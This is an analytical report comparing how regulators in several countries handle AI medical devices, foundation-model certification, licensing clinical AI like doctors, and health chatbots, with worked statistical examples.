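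Health Canada's February 2025 guidance on machine learning devices is closer to the American approach. A change plan contains a change description, a change protocol and an impact assessment, which largely match the parts of a plan in FDA's guidance. Plans matter most for devices in Classes III and IV, because Canadian law requires a licence amendment for any significant change to these devices. Health Canada expects manufacturers to justify their test data and acceptance criteria, and to consider differences between groups such as men and women. The guidance does not set a separate standard for generative models.

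South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published a guideline on generative AI devices in January 2025, which it described as the first of its kind in the world. The guideline covers which generative products count as medical devices and what evidence a submission should contain. The FDA was still asking the public for ideas on this subject in August 2026. Even with a dedicated guideline, sampling and scoring open-ended answers remain problems.

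China's 2022 registration guideline generally treats updates to the algorithm itself as major. An update based only on new training data is major if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. The guideline also sets conditions for databases used to test AI devices. Among other things, they should be closed, so that developers cannot see the test cases, and dynamic, so that the cases do not become outdated. The guideline predates the widespread use of large language models.

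### International principles

FDA, Health Canada and MHRA published ten principles for developing machine learning devices in 2021. The regulators recommend, for example, keeping training and test data independent, and assessing the clinician and the software as a team. In 2023 they added five principles for change plans, which should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. The principles have no legal force and contain no numbers, but they help explain why the Canadian and American plans are so alike.

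The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from many countries. According to its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, released in April 2026, whether measured performance is good enough depends on how serious the disease is, whether a later step in care would catch an error, and whether the output triggers treatment automatically. By this reasoning, a sensitivity of 85% might be acceptable for software that reorders a radiologist's worklist but not for software that discharges patients.

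IMDRF also describes using change plans to adapt a device to individual hospitals, either by choosing among settings that the manufacturer has validated or by retraining the model on local data. For general-purpose models, it advises manufacturers to examine the supplier's version history, update frequency and support commitments, and to watch for unexpected behaviour over time.

According to the draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), evidence from one country may sometimes support a decision in another if patients, disease and medical practice are similar. That could reduce duplicate studies. However, IMDRF states that the document is neither regulation nor guidance and does not imply that countries' rules are converging.

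### One retrained classifier, three regulators

Consider again the company whose software finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It retrains the model to reduce false alerts and tests both versions on the same patients:

| | Original | Retrained | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (420 patients with a collapsed lung) | 370 (88.1%) | 366 (87.1%) | −1.0 (−3.7 to +1.8) |
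| Specificity (1,600 patients without) | 1,440 (90.0%) | 1,472 (92.0%) | +2.0 (+0.8 to +3.2) |

The specificity interval assumes the versions disagree on 96 of the healthy patients. The update would meet the criteria in the earlier sample plan, which allowed a five-point loss of sensitivity and required better specificity.

In the EU, the outcome depends mainly on whether the notified body assessed the retraining plan at the start. If it did, the company can argue under the MDR that the update stays within what was assessed. Once the AI Act's duties apply in 2028, the update would not be a substantial modification under that law either, but the company would have to revise the accuracy figures in its instructions. Without such a plan, the company would have to determine whether the update affects compliance with either law, and neither provides a statistical test for this.

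In Great Britain, if the software is in a class that an Approved Body oversees, the company and the Approved Body must currently judge whether the change is significant. Under the draft regulations, the company could release the update if it had an approved plan. To follow MHRA's advice, it would also have to justify the five-point margin clinically by explaining why fewer false alerts are worth that possible loss of sensitivity.

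The change in sensitivity is not statistically significant, but the improvement in specificity is. Read literally, China's rule therefore makes this a major update that needs the regulator's approval, even though the device got better. If the company had tested only 200 healthy patients and found the same percentages, the interval for specificity would have run from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.4. The update would then have counted as minor, and the company would have avoided a review.

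### The requirements compared

| | Clinical evidence | Numerical or statistical rule | Planned changes | Generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Manufacturer justifies the amount; a notified body reviews it for most diagnostic software | Metrics and thresholds set in advance under the AI Act; no general figures | AI Act exempts changes planned in the initial assessment; under the MDR, depends on the notified body | No separate clinical test; software must be repeatable and reliable |
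| Great Britain | Depends on class; Class I manufacturers certify themselves | No general figures; MHRA advises clinically meaningful thresholds | Draft law allows plans that an Approved Body has approved, expected June 2027 | Airlock trials; some summarising tools are not devices |
| Japan | Trial or stored data, depending on the product | No common sample size or margin for planned changes | Authorities confirm the plan, then receive notice of each change | No separate route in IDATEN |
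| Canada | Manufacturer justifies test data and acceptance criteria | No general figures | Three-part plan similar to FDA's | No separate standard in the 2025 guidance |
| South Korea | Specific guideline for generative devices | No common pass mark | Significant changes generally need approval | Dedicated guideline since January 2025 |
| China | Independent testing; conditions for test databases | A significant difference in performance makes a data-based update major | Major updates need approval | 2022 guideline predates widespread use |
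| IMDRF (not binding) | Depends on intended use and risk | None | Supports plans, including for local retraining | Advises checks on the supplier and monitoring for unexpected behaviour |

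## Whether a certificate can attach to the model, the device or the use

Many medical products can run on the same language model. Current rules require each manufacturer to show that its own product works, even if much of the testing covers the same model. A regulator could instead certify the model once for every product built on it, or license an AI system to practise medicine as it would a doctor.

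### Certifying the model

A certificate for a model would need to state how often the model is wrong, which depends on what people ask it. Suppose a model gives bad advice in 2% of conversations about medicines, 4% of those about rashes and 20% of those about chest pain. The table shows the result for two products with different users:

| Product | Medicines | Rashes | Chest pain | Bad advice overall |
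|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy helpline | 80% of conversations | 15% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Urgent-care chatbot | 10% of conversations | 30% | 60% | 13.4% |

The certifier could publish the three rates separately and let each manufacturer calculate its own average. But the rates change with the prompt, as Omar and colleagues found, and with the users, as the Bean study found.

Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher, made a similar point about a White House order on voluntary government review of the most powerful models before release. He told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that such reviews examine the model, but the clinical risk arises where the model is deployed.

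A check on the model could still establish facts that are the same for every product using it, such as whether its training data included a public medical test.

### Certifying each device

Under current law, the manufacturer of each device has to prove that the finished product works. FDA noted in 2024 that developers generally do not intend foundation models for use as medical devices. A product may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins, as Penn LDI points out, and the manufacturer may be unable to inspect any of them.

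A manufacturer that tests a model on 3,000 representative cases learns the same amount about the model's failure rate whether or not it knows how the model works. But it can't tell from outside whether the model saw those cases in training. It also can't tell which rare inputs are likely to make the model fail, and a random sample will seldom include them.

A hospital can also unintentionally take on the manufacturer's role. Under the EU AI Act, it can become the "provider" of a high-risk system if it changes the system's intended purpose or significantly modifies it (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026, *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*).

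Certifying individual devices works least well for an AI system that coordinates several others, for example by choosing which software examines each intensive-care patient. If a task depends on three components that each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the task succeeds only 86% of the time. Freyer and colleagues suggest approving the medical components separately, but also considering how an update to one affects the whole system.

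### What a master file would add

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, which would let reviewers see information that the device manufacturer cannot. According to Hall Render, the file could cover:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data;
- supported uses, known limitations and ways it fails;
- results on health benchmarks, including results for subgroups;
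- guardrails, commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

The model's developer would send the file directly to FDA, which would keep it confidential. FDA already accepts master files from other suppliers, and asks the supplier to give its customer a letter of authorisation to include in the customer's own submission. Reviewers can then consult the file without the customer seeing it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a gel capsule maker, which can tell FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug manufacturer.

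A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. Benchmark results in the file would come from the supplier's prompts and settings, so they could not replace tests of the deployed configuration. Confidentiality also limits the file's usefulness. If the file showed that the model often misunderstood a particular dialect, FDA could ask for more tests, but the manufacturer might not learn of the problem until it had finished its study.

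Suppliers may not want to take part. Innolitics quotes FDA's phrase "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are probably a small part of a large AI company's business, and a master file would give a regulator a written record of the model's known failures. Innolitics thinks disclosure could help a supplier stand out. That seems plausible when suppliers are competing for device makers, but less so once a manufacturer has built its product around one model.

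Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation of each model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. The documentation must include the architecture, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Suppliers can protect trade secrets, and many open-source models are exempt.

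Unlike a master file, this documentation goes to the device maker, which can use it to plan tests. But it does not have to include error rates for medical tasks or results for patient groups, so the device maker would still have to measure those itself.

### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a licence for autonomous clinical AI in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman described to Penn LDI how it might work for a system providing primary care at a rural clinic:

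1. The system takes all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on each.
2. It works under supervision at the clinic, as a newly qualified doctor would. Clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately on a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
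4. The licence lasts one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run the scheme. States would have to accept its certificates.

In *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), Oscar Freyer and colleagues at TU Dresden treat licensing as a longer-term option. Their short-term suggestions include leaving some requirements unenforced or classifying certain systems as non-medical. In the medium term, developers could choose voluntary alternative routes to market, with regulators relying more on data from actual use. Eventually, systems could go through structured training and gain autonomy only after performing safely and effectively. The team considers the medium-term options the most realistic.

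The idea has reached policymakers. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports that the UK's national commission proposed requiring autonomous systems to demonstrate their abilities over time before taking on more complex work. In the US, Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would create a licensing board that needs a two-thirds majority to restrict what AI systems may do. This would make it hard to narrow a licence when the evidence was worrying but incomplete. Bergman would prefer that states not certify clinical competence at all.

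In an editorial on an earlier licensing proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues, Rittenberg (2025) argues that some central regulation would probably still be needed to assess potential harms before deployment. Rittenberg also asks who would be liable for errors and whether licensing boards could develop the expertise.

### What an exam score predicts

An exam is a sample of questions, so a score of 80% on 300 of them has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, whether a person or a model took it. Inferring from that score how well the test-taker will perform with patients is harder. Examiners have long experience of how people with a given score later perform, and they know that human candidates have spent years in medical school. A language model does not come from that population, so the same score may not predict the same performance.

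For example, suppose an exam has 200 easy questions and 100 hard ones. A doctor and a model both get 240 right, but they make different mistakes:

| | Easy questions correct | Hard questions correct | Exam score | Correct in a clinic where 95% of cases are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 196 of 200 (98%) | 44 of 100 (44%) | 80% | 95.3% |
| Model | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80% | 80% |

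The model would make about four times as many mistakes in the clinic as the doctor, even though their exam scores are equal. A model with the doctor's pattern of errors would do just as well as the doctor, but the total score does not show which pattern a model has.

Regulators could try to learn how models' exam scores relate to their clinical performance. They would need both measurements for many models, and models from the same supplier would not be fully independent evidence. The relationship might also change with each new generation of models.

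A model also makes the same kinds of mistakes in every clinic that uses it, whereas doctors who pass the same exam have different gaps in their knowledge.

Supervised practice is therefore the stronger part of the Bergman proposal, because it tests the system on real patients in the intended setting. But if clinicians review 1,000 visits and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 330, or about 60 serious errors a year in a clinic with 20,000 annual visits. The same calculation applies to a newly qualified doctor, but an AI system can change when its supplier releases an update, so its licence should name the exact configuration.

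Although the proposal compares the system to a doctor, the licence would cover one system, with a defined scope, in one setting. Most device authorisations are broader and let a manufacturer sell to any hospital. The narrower licence would fit the evidence better but require many more confirmed cases. If 50 clinics each had to confirm 171 cases of a disease, as in the earlier example with a 75% goal, they would need 8,550 in total.

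### Chatbots that make no medical claims

People also ask about their health on general chatbots, whose suppliers may claim no medical purpose. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside FDA's purview. It also cites a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. That figure leaves out questions about physical illness and does not show how often people asked or whether they followed the advice.

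The legal position is less settled than current practice suggests. Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, reports that Bressman and colleagues think general-purpose language models in clinical use probably meet the definition of a medical device. The disagreement is partly about what shows a supplier's intent. A supplier can point to its terms of use, but FDA can also consider the product's design. Covington notes that the August 2026 paper does not settle which generative functions are devices.

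FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support doesn't settle it either. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the guidance interprets an exemption Congress passed in 2016. Going by Cooley's account and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
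- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that advises patients fails the last two criteria, and the CITI Program, a training provider, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". Giving the chatbot to nurses instead might not exempt it, because JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that software for time-critical decisions is still a device. The exemption matters only for software that would otherwise be a device, so a general chatbot doesn't have to meet any of the criteria. It stays outside regulation because its supplier claims no medical purpose.

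For exempt software, the professional's review takes the place of FDA's. If a tool gives bad advice in 10% of cases and doctors catch 80% of the errors, 2% of patients are affected. If doctors come to trust the tool and catch only half, the share rises to 5%. FDA warns in its guidance about this tendency to rely too much on software, known as automation bias. Someone using a general chatbot at home may have nobody to catch the errors.

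Two products could therefore use the same model and give the same answer about chest pain, yet only the one sold for triage would need evidence. This gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots however companies market them.

A full device study would not suit a product with no defined medical task, but suppliers could at least measure how often the product gives dangerous advice. If independent clinicians read 3,000 randomly chosen health conversations and found dangerous advice in 30, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. The supplier would need a lawful way to share the conversations, and the result would not measure how many people acted on the advice.

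### Moving a triage chatbot from adults to children

Suppose a company has tested a triage chatbot in adults. It recommended emergency care in 285 of 300 emergencies (95%), and the company now wants to offer it to parents of sick children. This would be a new intended use with its own evidence requirements, but the company would not have to start from nothing:

| Evidence from adults | Does it carry over? |
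|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, logging and version control | Yes, if those parts of the system stay the same |
| Unit conversions and other arithmetic | Yes, but doses based on a child's weight need new tests |
| Consistency over repeated runs | Partly; the company should repeat a sample with parents' messages |
| Accuracy of the AI grader | No; paediatricians need to check its grades on answers about children |
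| Medical knowledge | No; normal values and warning signs differ by age |
| Tests with users | No; a parent describes the symptoms, and a baby cannot answer questions |
| Missed emergencies and needless referrals | No; the company must measure both again |

A resting heart rate of 150 beats per minute is normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult. A fever that an adult might safely treat with rest needs urgent assessment in a six-week-old baby. A chatbot that learned to reassure adults well could therefore be dangerous when used for infants.

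To show that sensitivity in children is above 90% when it expects 95%, the company needs 301 paediatric emergencies by the usual formula, and the chatbot must recognise at least 282 of them. Such cases may be hard to find. *Essential Concepts in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for paediatric providers, notes that research on children gets less funding than research on adults and that data formats and quality vary between medical centres.

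Adding the adult results would reduce the number of children needed, but the chatbot could then pass while falling short of the 90% goal for children. With 100 children and all 300 adults, it would need 372 correct answers out of 400. It answered 285 of the adult cases correctly, so it would pass by recognising only 87 of the 100 paediatric emergencies.

Statisticians can give the adult data less weight. If each adult counted as a fifth of a case, the adults would contribute 60 cases, 57 of them correct, and the company would need 241 children. But if the true sensitivity in children were exactly 90%, the chance of wrongly accepting the chatbot would rise from about 1.7% to 4.6%. FDA could reasonably accept some borrowing from the adult data if it had good reason to expect similar performance in children and adults. The differences between infants and adults make that hard to argue here,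 though it may be more plausible for 17-year-olds.

Even 301 children might not be enough, because children differ so much from one another. If 15 of them were babies under three months old, the chatbot could miss all 15 of those emergencies and still pass, as long as it made no more than four other mistakes. The company should therefore set a separate criterion for young babies. If the chatbot recognised all of 59 independent emergencies in that age group, that would show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity for them was above 95%.
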